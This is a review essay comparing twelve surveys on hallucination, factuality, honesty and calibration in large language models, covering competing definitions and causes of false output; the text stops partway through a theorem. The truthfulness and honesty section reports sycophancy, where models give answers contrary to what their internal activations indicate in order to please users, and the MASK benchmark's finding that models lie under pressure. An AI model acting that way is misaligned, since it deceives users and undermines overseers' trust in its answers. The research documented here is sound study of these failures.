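# Surveys of truthfulness and reliability in large language models: what they agree on and where they disagree

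## The surveys, how they were made and the concepts they share

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text, including answers to questions. Their answers are nearly always fluent, but some are false. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of two. It answered 6, and nothing in the answer suggested a mistake. The correct digit is 5 (the number begins 1.4142135).

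Researchers study such errors under several names, of which hallucination is the best known. They have published so many papers so quickly that some researchers now write surveys, in which they collect other people's experiments, sort them and try to draw overall conclusions. Twelve of these surveys, written between 2022 and August 2026, cover most of the field. They are written for readers who already know five terms.

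### Background: five terms

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when the developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text, much of it from the web. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a completion machine that has absorbed grammar and many facts but was trained to continue text. When a fact is obscure, the model may continue with an answer that has the right form but is false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's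 doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o gave a title and the year 2002, DeepSeek a different title and 2005, and Llama a third title and 2007. All three titles were wrong, as were the years, since Kalai finished in 2001.

Post-training turns a model that completes text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a separate preference model to predict these choices, then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the preference model scores highly.

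A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Yuxia Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares fourteen datasets. One of them, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and the score is the share that a model gets right.

Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages and giving them to the model along with the question. One reason to do this is that pretraining stops at some date. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Cunxiang Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange in which a user asks ChatGPT when Russia attacked Kyiv, and ChatGPT replies that no attack had taken place as of its last update in September 2021. A current news page in the prompt would have supplied the missing fact.

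Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model can state its confidence when asked, and researchers can also compute it from the token probabilities. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Siheng Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition, which is that 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other level. A model that is right only half the time still meets this definition if it reports 50% confidence in every answer. The common failure is overconfidence. In an example from Shorinwa and colleagues, a model claimed to be "100% confident" in its answer to a question about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, but the answer failed a fact check.

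### Twelve surveys in four families

The surveys overlap heavily, but they address different questions about the same mistake, such as the wrong digit in the earlier example. Surveys of hallucination classify the error and look for its cause in how the model was made. Surveys of factuality examine how often the model gets such facts wrong and whether a web search would help. The honesty survey distinguishes between a model that had the right digit stored but failed to give it and one that lacked the digit but failed to admit it. Surveys of uncertainty and abstention look for a score that would have flagged the 6 as doubtful and a rule for when the model should decline to answer.

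The surveys of hallucination are the oldest family. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) wrote *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* before the release of ChatGPT. They mainly covered systems built for a single task, such as summarising or translating, and judged most errors against the text the system was given. Chatbots often answer without such a text, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, and Huang and colleagues widened the term to include conflicts with facts about the world. Later surveys mostly extend that approach. Chaozhuo Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, add formal definitions and learning theory, and claim to demonstrate that hallucination is unavoidable. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, divide the causes more finely, across six stages of development. Lamba, Tiwari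 and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, distinguish correcting an existing answer from preventing hallucination earlier, in the data and training.

Among the factuality surveys, the one by Cunxiang Wang and colleagues gives the most space to specialist fields such as medicine and law. The survey by Yuxia Wang and colleagues is only nine pages long, and many of those pages discuss the difficulty of grading long answers automatically. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of language models to check claims and, despite its title, excludes papers that only analyse hallucination.

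*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) covers refusals of every kind, grouping a model's refusal of a dangerous request with its admission of ignorance. The surveys do not yet agree on how to classify uncertainty methods. Shorinwa and colleagues sort them by what they use to estimate uncertainty, such as token probabilities or the model's own statement of confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) covers much the same methods but sorts them by whether the uncertainty arises in the input, the reasoning, the parameters or the prediction.

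The dates in the table are those of the first public version.

| Family | Survey | First version | Scope | Organising scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Ji and colleagues | February 2022 | Summaries, dialogue, question answering, text from data tables, translation, image captions | Causes, metrics and remedies in general, then task by task |
| Hallucination | Zhang and colleagues | September 2023 | Language models, chiefly conflicts with world knowledge | Conflict with the input, with earlier output or with facts; remedies by training stage |
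| Hallucination | Huang and colleagues | November 2023 | Language models, including those with retrieval | Factuality against faithfulness; causes in data, training and inference, each with its remedies |
| Hallucination | Chaozhuo Li and colleagues | 2025 | Language models, with mathematical theory | Mathematical origins, empirical causes, evaluation, detection, mitigation |
| Hallucination | Alansari and Luqman | 2025 | Language models, including work on less-resourced languages | Six stages of causes, five classes of detection, four of mitigation |
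| Hallucination | Lamba and colleagues | August 2026 | 30 selected studies | Cause, detection, mitigation and prevention, each across data, training and inference |
| Factuality | Cunxiang Wang and colleagues | October 2023 | Models alone and with retrieval; specialist fields | Impact, evaluation, analysis of causes, enhancement |
| Factuality | Yuxia Wang and colleagues | February 2024 | Measuring and improving factuality | Benchmarks by answer format; remedies by stage |
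| Factuality | Rahman and colleagues | 2025 | 64 articles on fact-checking | Five questions: metrics, hallucination, datasets, prompting and fine-tuning, retrieval |
| Honesty | Siheng Li and colleagues | September 2024 | What models know about their own knowledge, and whether they express it | Self-knowledge and self-expression |
| Uncertainty and abstention | Wen and colleagues | July 2024 | Declining to answer | The query, the model, human values |
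| Uncertainty and abstention | Shorinwa and colleagues | December 2024 | Confidence estimates, with uses as far afield as robotics | Token probabilities, stated confidence, similarity in meaning between answers, internal mechanisms |

### How the authors chose their studies

Most of these surveys are narrative reviews, in which the authors read widely and discuss what they judge important. Zhang and colleagues explain in two sentences that they picked papers with novel insights, robust results or reliable evaluation methods, and preferred recent ones. Wen and colleagues included whatever fell under one of their three perspectives. Such a review can be very good, but another team could not repeat the selection, and readers cannot tell which contrary results the authors left out.

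A systematic review lists its databases, search terms, dates and criteria, and how many papers remain after each step. Rahman and colleagues did this for January 2021 to September 2025. Their search returned 14,685 records, a figure they call inflated because they had to search the preprint server arXiv one keyword at a time and so counted many papers more than once. They kept 64. Lamba and colleagues started with 157 candidates and kept 112 after reading titles and abstracts. They then removed 7 duplicates, 5 papers because of their language and 58 whose full text they could not obtain. They read the remaining 42 and kept 30.

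The second procedure is weaker than it looks in its flow chart. Lamba and colleagues excluded 58 papers because the full text was unavailable, nearly twice the 30 they kept, which is hard to explain in a field where so many authors post their work for free. Their starting figure of 157, from arXiv, Google Scholar and two publishers' libraries together, is also oddly low. Rahman and colleagues got more than 9,000 hits from arXiv alone, duplicates included, so Lamba and colleagues presumably narrowed the field before counting. They also say they favoured representative and influential studies over completeness, as narrative reviewers do. Their 30 studies are therefore a sample of well-known work, and the proportions among them can't be taken as proportions in the literature.

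Both kinds of survey mainly classify, count and describe studies. They rarely pool measured effects into one estimate, which is what gives a medical meta-analysis its force. Pooling would be difficult because the studies use different questions and measures: some researchers report accuracy, others exact matches or the share of correct items among the first ten. Error rates also vary widely. Yuxia Wang and colleagues list the rates that human annotators found in datasets of open-ended answers, most of them written by ChatGPT, and these run from 12.3% on HaluEval to 68.0% on FreshQA. An average would mainly reflect which datasets someone had chosen to include.

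The surveys are also far from independent of one another. Seven of the later ones cite Ji and colleagues when they define hallucination. SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions for testing whether a model recognises what it cannot know, appears in both the honesty survey by Siheng Li and colleagues and the factuality survey by Yuxia Wang and colleagues. R-tuning, a method of training models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, appears in the factuality survey and in Wen and colleagues. The experiments that the surveys cite also reuse the same question sets. In the first fifty references of Yuxia Wang and colleagues, researchers used HotpotQA eleven times and TruthfulQA five times. So when five surveys make the same claim about a remedy, readers should judge it by the number of separate experiments cited for it, which is sometimes one or two.

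### Dates and models

*Siren's Song* was accepted by a journal 21 months after it appeared as a preprint. Yuxia Wang and colleagues date the preprint to 3 September 2023. The journal *Computational Linguistics* received the manuscript on 4 September 2024 and accepted it on 12 June 2025. Zhang and colleagues updated the text before publication. The journal version shows an error made by Llama 3.1 70B, a model that did not exist in 2023. But the three-part scheme is the same as in the preprint, so a reader who sees only the journal's date will think the framework is newer than it is.

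Surveys with late searches also miss recent work. Lamba and colleagues published in August 2026 but searched the literature of 2020 to 2025, which leaves out at least the first seven months of 2026. The papers they searched also lag behind the models they test, because it takes time to run experiments on a new model and publish the results.

The models named in the surveys show roughly how old the evidence is. Ji and colleagues wrote in the period of BERT, BART, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Cunxiang Wang and colleagues list about thirty general-purpose models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. The prominent examples in Lamba and colleagues are Llama 2, Claude and GPT-4. Alansari and Luqman, writing in 2025, introduce the subject with ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, although Google had already dropped the name Bard. By late 2026 newer systems had replaced every model version named here. A definition of calibration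 or an account of how a detection method works is still valid after the models are replaced, but error rates go out of date, and a percentage in a survey from 2025 may well describe ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

### What the surveys leave out

Alansari and Luqman rated eleven earlier surveys on eight features. Their ticks are unevenly spread:

| Feature | Earlier surveys with it, of eleven |
|---|---|
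| States limitations and future work | 10 |
| Proposes a new classification of mitigation methods | 8 |
| Reviews benchmark datasets | 8 |
| Reviews evaluation metrics | 6 |
| Analyses causes | 5 |
| Proposes a new classification of detection methods | 4 |
| Covers multilingual detection and mitigation | 1 |
| Reviews reasoning-based methods | 1 |

A 2024 survey of automatic evaluation by Qi and colleagues has the only tick for multilingual work, and a 2024 survey of mitigation by Tonmoy and colleagues has the only one for reasoning. Alansari and Luqman use "reasoning-based methods" to mean techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps, and chain-of-verification, in which the model drafts an answer and then checks it. The reasoning column does not separate out models trained to reason at length before answering.

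Tables like this one should be read with some caution, because each team chooses the columns and rates its own survey. Alansari and Luqman give theirs all eight ticks. Yuxia Wang and colleagues, Chaozhuo Li and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Lamba and colleagues print similar comparisons, and each team gives itself full marks. Teams can also rate other surveys harshly. Lamba and colleagues mark Ji and colleagues' survey as not covering detection at any stage, although it has a whole section on metrics that measure hallucination. Even so, only one of the eleven surveys gets a tick for languages other than English, which is too few for strict marking to explain. Lamba and colleagues' table, published a year later, has thirteen columns and none for language. The gap matters in practice because, as Alansari and Luqman note, translation systems are especially prone to invent meaning in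 languages with little training text.

Two further omissions are harder to see because no comparison table has a column for them. Wen and colleagues looked for research on abstention during pretraining and found none, so everything known about teaching a model to say "I don't know" concerns later stages. Cunxiang Wang and colleagues cover only undisputed facts whose truth someone can determine. This is a sensible way to get clean measurements, but it leaves them with little evidence about questions on which reference works disagree.

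## What counts as a hallucination: the competing definitions

The surveys use "hallucination" for overlapping but different sets of errors. In psychiatry, the term means a perception without an external stimulus. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's use for language models to 2019 work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers who later extended the term to chatbots chose different standards for what counts as an error.

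### Three taxonomies

Ji and colleagues classify hallucinations by comparing the output with the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, a news text gives 2019 as the year the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, and a summary of it gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. It may well be true, and true additions can make a text more informative. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers still treat such additions with caution because nobody can check them against the source.

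Zhang and colleagues sort hallucinations by what the answer conflicts with. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from the instruction or material the user supplied, as when a user writes about a friend called Hill and the summary calls him Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts something the model said earlier. For example, an answer about the commissioner of the NBA starts with Adam Silver and ends with his predecessor, Stern. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established knowledge or cannot be verified by it, as when a model names the wrong queen as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting because they want a standard that people can apply, though they admit that this includes harmless content, such as an idea for a research paper. They don't count "I don't know" as a hallucination, and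 list it as a separate problem, under-informativeness.

Huang and colleagues use two families, factuality and faithfulness, and divide each further:

| Family | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality: contradiction | Entity error | Edison invented the telephone (it was Bell) |
| Factuality: contradiction | Relation error | Edison invented the light bulb (he improved earlier designs) |
| Factuality: fabrication | Unverifiable statement | The building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the Parisian tiger, an animal for which there is no evidence |
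| Factuality: fabrication | Overclaim | People widely recognise the tower's construction as the start of green architecture worldwide |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | The user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers the question |
| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | The text puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, the summary in mountain ranges |
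| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | The model reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3 |

Zhang and colleagues use "context" to mean what the model has already written, while Huang and colleagues use it to mean what the user has provided. The subtypes also overlap. The x = 3 error, for example, contradicts the model's own working and is also false, so it could go in either family.

### One note, four answers

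The definitions classify some ordinary answers differently. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, the text given to the model states that Google was founded in 2001, when the true year is 1998. A user might paste in a note containing that sentence and ask the model to summarise it or answer from it.

| Answer | Ji and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
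|---|---|---|---|
| "Google was founded in 1998" (true, contradicts the note) | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting | Context inconsistency |
| "Google was founded in 2001" (false, copies the note) | Not a hallucination | Fact-conflicting | Factual contradiction |
| "Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google" (true, absent from the note) | Extrinsic | Input-conflicting | Unclear |
| "Google was founded in 2001", with no note supplied | No source to compare with | Fact-conflicting | Factual contradiction |

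The true answer in the top row is a hallucination under all three schemes, and *The Map of Misbelief* also classes it as intrinsic. Many users would welcome the correction, but a lawyer who wanted a summary of a witness statement would not, because the summary has to report what the witness said.

The sentence about Page and Brin, a harmless addition to the input, is the hardest to place. Zhang and colleagues would probably call it input conflict, which they define as deviation from the input. They describe giving Llama 3.1 70B some paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asking which temple in Japan his mentor returned to. The model named one that the paragraphs did not mention, and they call this a clear case of input conflict, whether or not the name was right. The classification is less clear under Huang and colleagues' definitions. The sentence is true, so it isn't a factuality error. They define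 unfaithfulness as divergence from the user's input, which could include an addition, but their example of context inconsistency is a contradiction.

Usage has also shifted on this point. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) notes that recent papers on language models used the term only for non-factual statements or fabricated, unverifiable ones. They no longer counted true additions, which Ji and colleagues had included a year earlier. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers a sensible compromise. Its taxonomy of eleven types includes "baseless information", which is an error only in tasks where the output must keep to the given text. The sentence about Page and Brin is then an error in a summary of the note but acceptable in an answer to a question about Google. The drawback is that nobody can label a sentence without knowing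 what the user asked for.

The meaning of "extrinsic" has changed more than that of any other term. Ji and colleagues used it for statements that could not be verified from the source. Huang and colleagues, describing the same category, write that neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify the statement. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses it for output inconsistent with the training data or with reality. *The Map of Misbelief* uses it for output not grounded in the training data, on the reasoning that a model trained on all of Wikipedia ought to answer correctly about anything Wikipedia covers. Under the oldest of these definitions, the Page and Brin sentence is extrinsic and an unprompted "2001" has no category. The newest definition reverses both classifications. Two papers can therefore each report a rate of extrinsic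 hallucination while counting entirely different errors.

Training data is also an awkward standard because outsiders usually can't inspect it and it contains falsehoods. Huang and colleagues give the example of the claim that Edison invented the light bulb, a misconception that a model repeats because it occurs so often in the training text. The training data supports that answer even though it is wrong.

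The two popular pairs of terms don't correspond to each other either. Alansari and Luqman point out that a factuality hallucination may be intrinsic or extrinsic, which makes sense if one pair describes how the output relates to a source and the other how it relates to the world.

Finer categories do not settle these questions, because people struggle to apply them. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write errors of specified types and used the same model to filter out failures. Two of the researchers then independently judged whether each sampled item fitted its type. They agreed on 80.56% of the items, and only 66.37% were judged to fit. Errors that arise in normal use are likely to be harder to sort, since these were written to match a definition and judged by people who had drawn up the taxonomy.

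### Truthfulness and honesty

All these schemes compare an answer with a document, an instruction, the world or the model's own earlier text, but not with what the model represents as true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) draws the distinction that most later work uses: a truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest system avoids stating what it does not believe. The paper favours truthfulness as the public standard for AI systems, in part because outsiders can check a statement against the world more easily than against a model's beliefs.

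A model can have either property without the other. A model that has learned 2001 as Google's founding year and gives that year is honest but untruthful. If it has learned 2001 but answers 1998 because the user seems to expect it, the answer is true but the model is dishonest. If it has learned 1998 but answers 2001 to please a user, the answer is false and the model is dishonest. Huang and colleagues review evidence for this last pattern, known as sycophancy. Several studies found that a model's internal activations carry information about whether a statement is true, and that models trained on human feedback sometimes give answers that conflict with that information. The taxonomy classes the resulting error as a factual contradiction, just as it would an honest mistake. The two errors need different remedies, because supplying more facts will not help a model that has already learned the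 correct one.

The survey by Siheng Li and colleagues divides honesty into self-knowledge, a model's ability to tell what it knows from what it doesn't, and self-expression, its ability to put that knowledge, including any doubt, faithfully into words. A confident guess about a fact the model doesn't know points to a failure of self-knowledge, or to a failure of self-expression if the model registered a doubt but didn't express it.

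To measure honesty separately from accuracy, researchers need some evidence of what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built the MASK benchmark for this. They first ask about a proposition in neutral terms to find out what the model takes to be true. They then give the model a reason to say otherwise, for instance by assigning it a role in which the truth is inconvenient. If its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, that counts as a lie, whether or not the neutral answer was correct. They score accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral answer with the facts. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

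That result is good evidence that accuracy scores can't substitute for honesty scores, but it has limits. The "belief" in MASK is itself something the model said, under a prompt the researchers judged neutral. A lie told to serve an assigned role also differs from an everyday error about a date, and the models are from early 2025 or before.

### What researchers mean by the word

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024) audited the use of "hallucination" in 103 publications and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), the audit found that definitions drifted and that researchers defined the term differently from how affected users experienced the problem. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same audit that the share of papers defining the term had fallen steadily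 since 2021, and that 40.46% of respondents preferred the word "fabrication". Müller and colleagues cite Maleki and colleagues (2024), who searched fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage. They also cite a philosophical objection by Hicks and colleagues (2024) that hallucination implies misperception, whereas a language model is indifferent to the truth.

Kim and colleagues then did an audit of their own. They took every text-based paper with "hallucination" in its title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, which gave 91 papers, and recorded how each defined the term:

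| Definition of hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a given text | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

Some of this variation in definitions reflects subject matter more than confusion. The papers that define hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source mostly deal with translation, summarising or retrieval, where the model works from a source text. The split between the two largest groups is harder to justify, since both are concerned with factual errors and disagree only about whether a hedged error, such as "it may have been 2001, but I'm not sure", should count.

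Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, before telling them what the study was about. Of these, 23 said that hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen named the availability of knowledge (whether the model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has) as important for classifying errors. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, but the mismatch also appears in the audit. Of the 32 papers in the published list that use the confident-error definition, fewer than half (15) at least acknowledge a difference between hallucination and uncertainty, 7 use uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination (including an earlier paper by Kim, Gal and others), and 10 treat all wrong outputs alike.

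### A reference world for every test

Liu and colleagues, who first circulated their proposal in December 2025, argue that each definition contains the same unstated parts and that researchers should state them. They do not favour any one definition. In their opening example, a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarising might call this a hallucination because the model contradicted its source, while one who works on general question answering might call it correct.

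Anyone who designs a test has to settle three things under this scheme. The reference world, W, is whatever fixes the truth for the task, such as a document, a database, the state of a web page or the rules of chess. The view, V, is the part of that world that the model can see. The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when two disagree. The evaluator then breaks an output y, produced in response to an input x, into its separate claims C(y), and a truth function T marks each one as true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

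∃ c ∈ C(y) such that T(x, c) = false, given W and P

In the Google example, the scheme classifies "1998" as the hallucination if the chosen policy ranks the note above outside knowledge, and "2001" if it ranks outside knowledge above the note. The scheme also covers agents, which are models that act as well as write. In another example, an agent has to press "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent hallucinates when it says it will click the Submit button, because this is a false claim about the page. If it had described the page correctly but chosen a bad action, Liu and colleagues would count that as a planning error rather than a hallucination.

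This is a useful checklist for benchmark designers, and it explains how a model can improve at summarising faithfully while getting worse on facts. It is less convincing as a unification of the older definitions, because the formula counts false claims but not unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues count everything unverifiable, and Ji and colleagues count every addition that the source doesn't support. Liu and colleagues can match those verdicts only if a designer adds a rule that whatever the source omits is false. Their own summarising example comes close to this by treating the article as a complete description of events.

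A second tension concerns the model's beliefs. Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors in the model's internal picture of the world, excluding cases in which a model internally represents its uncertainty but has learned to sound confident. Yet the formula refers only to the claims in the output, so it doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that a model with an excellent internal picture can still hallucinate by overclaiming. The formula therefore measures truthfulness, in the sense used above, although the accompanying argument is partly about belief.

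Liu and colleagues answer several objections, including the view of many researchers that hallucination is mainly a matter of calibration and that a model would solve it by admitting its doubts. They reply that an agent unable to find the button might avoid a false claim by saying it is unsure, but the payment would still not go through. They concede that open questions about the world have no complete reference, and suggest using a bounded and dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. Evaluators would then judge consistency with the snapshot instead of absolute truth, which turns factuality into faithfulness to a very large document. Brunello (2026) similarly argues in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* that whether the older terms, factuality and faithfulness, differ depends on what serves as the fact.

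### Asking the question again

Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, where "confident" means only that the model doesn't express doubt. They reject fluency as the criterion because nearly everything current models write is fluent. They use confidence instead because a false answer without any sign of doubt gives the reader no cue to check it.

They then sort wrong answers by asking again. The tester rephrases the question without adding hints, varies the instruction and changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The results give three labels:

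- Semantic illusion: the model got the original question wrong but answers at least one variant correctly. The name comes from an experiment on people, who readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah.
- Confabulation: every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt. Doctors use the word for false memories that fill a gap.
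- Expressed uncertainty: no answer is right, and at least one includes an admission of doubt. Kim and colleagues do not count this as hallucination.

The reasoning is that a model which gets the answer right under some phrasing must have had access to the fact, so simple changes to the prompt may recover it, while a confabulation probably needs outside information or retraining. Kim and colleagues tried the test with short factual questions on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They checked that the paraphrases did not hint at the right answer by making it more probable. About ten paraphrases gave fairly stable labels, and their chance-corrected agreement with the labels from all thirty was about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. When they reran 14 published detection and correction methods, the methods corrected confabulations far less often than semantic illusions, so the distinction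 matters in practice.

The labels depend heavily on what the tester tries, however. More variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, and Kim and colleagues therefore call the confabulation rate an upper bound on missing knowledge. The instructions matter even more:

| Instructions tried | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
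| Three that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that invites "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Kim and colleagues apply the label to the question, not to each individual answer. If a model answers the original question with a confident falsehood, says "I don't know" to one of the variants and is never right, the question counts as expressed uncertainty, not as a hallucination. In the table, one extra instruction that leaves the original wording unchanged lowers the total for the two kinds of hallucination from 98% to 68%. Conversely, a model that declines the original question and gets one variant right meets the formal condition for a semantic illusion, so an honest "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, which can't be what a definition based on confidence is meant to do.

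A model can also show "access" to a fact by luck, because one correct answer is enough. That standard is reasonable for names but risky for questions with few possible answers. A model guessing the seventh decimal of the square root of two at random would be right at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. Kim and colleagues used questions with short phrases as answers, where lucky hits are rarer. But for a typical semantic illusion in their study, Gemma answered only 17% of the variants correctly and Llama only 13%. This looks more like a weak association than knowledge the model failed to apply, and it might be better to report the percentage than to treat one success as decisive.

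### Working without an agreed definition

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, doubts that the field has a firm grasp of the concept, even for the simple task of turning a table of data into text. He examined the existing classifications of hallucination and omission, proposed a logical synthesis of them, and concluded that all current thinking about the subject still had limitations. The newer proposals differ on omission. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion but misses expectations, and its shares fall 8%. A summary that gave only the revenue would contain no false claim, and so no hallucination under their formula, but it could badly mislead an investor. Xu and colleagues do list omission as a type of hallucination, for tasks that require a complete account.

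Brunello complains that nobody has a quantitative definition, meaning a clear metric that identifies hallucinations beyond dispute, and that detection is hard to put into practice without one. Müller and colleagues object that every taxonomy relates the text to a reference rather than to the person reading it. A hedged error that a user notices and a confident one that a user acts on can get the same label, though only the second does harm. Kim and colleagues' emphasis on confidence partly answers this objection, since it separates errors that come with a warning from errors that don't.

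Theorists can avoid the dispute by assuming that some set of outputs counts as errors, without specifying which, and proving results about any such set, as Kalai and colleagues do in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper that Cossio summarises, similarly assumes a function that assigns one correct output to every input and calls any mismatch a hallucination. The proofs then hold whichever definition a reader prefers. People who build benchmarks have to choose a definition, because someone must mark each answer right or wrong, and their choice affects the scores.

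## Why models state falsehoods, and whether this can be eliminated

The surveys agree more about where false statements come from than about what to call them. Lamba and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both sort the causes into data, training and inference (when the model writes its answer), and Cossio uses the similar groups of data, model and prompt. For most of the causes they list, the surveys give a plausible mechanism and an example of an error. Only a few causes are supported by an experiment that isolates them.

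### Causes by stage

Training data can mislead a model by containing falsehoods or by leaving facts out. The effect of falsehoods is well documented. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites three studies in which models repeated errors from their training text, and adds that post-training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The effect of gaps is harder to isolate. In an example from Lamba and colleagues, a user asks for the population of Atlantis and gets a precise number. They classify this error under inference because the model is extrapolating, but accept that their categories overlap, and one could equally attribute the error to gaps in the data.

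The training-stage cause most often suspected is the pretraining objective, since a model trained to continue text can produce a plausible falsehood as easily as a truth. The surveys mostly argue this informally, but the argument also has a mathematical version, described below. Another training-stage cause is a poor representation of the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, although there is only one. The model reads the word in chunks (D/EEP/SEE/K), which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. This suggests that the reasoning helped, but the two models may differ in other ways.

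Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of fine-tuning more directly by training models on information that was new to them. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, this lowered the hallucination rate at first but raised it as training continued.

Chaozhuo Li and colleagues worry more broadly that post-training encourages detailed, definite answers even to questions beyond the model's knowledge. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 partly support this. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. A model can become less calibrated without making more false statements, however. Santosh Vempala, who worked on the theory below, notes in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training reduced hallucination as well as calibration. The evidence on internal activations,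 mentioned earlier in connection with sycophancy, also suggests that models give some false answers even when their activations contain a usable warning sign.

The surveys disagree about whether randomness in generation causes errors or helps to avoid them. A setting called temperature, T, controls how randomly a model picks its words. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a value below 1 makes the most likely token even more likely. Lamba and colleagues blame low temperatures for entrenching confident errors, while Sun and colleagues (2025), in a list that Kalai and colleagues cite, blame randomness. Either can be right, depending on whether the most likely answer is correct. Suppose a model gives 60% to the correct year and 40% to a wrong one. It errs 40% of the time at T = 1, about 31% at T = 0.5, and never if it always takes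 the most likely token. If the wrong year has the 60%, the error rates are 60%, about 69% and 100%. Temperature changes how often a model states its most likely answer, but it can't supply a missing fact. An early error can also lead to others, because each token influences the next. In one of Lamba and colleagues' examples, a model calls a historical figure a doctor when he was a lawyer, and then builds a fictitious life story on the mistake.

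### Errors from error-free data

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining would produce errors even if every training text were true. The article appeared in *Nature*, and three of its four authors work or have worked for OpenAI. The claim needs a proof because a model can avoid all errors, for example by always replying "I don't know" or by only reciting true training texts.

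The proof links writing to the easier task of judging whether a text is valid. It divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training texts come from a distribution, p, that includes only valid texts. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it writes a text in E.

Now use the model as a classifier. Half of the test texts come from p, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. The tester doesn't ask the model for a verdict, but looks up the probability that the model gives to each text and counts the text as valid if this exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv (for "is it valid"). Theorem 1 then holds for any model:

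err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that p and p̂ assign to the texts above the threshold.

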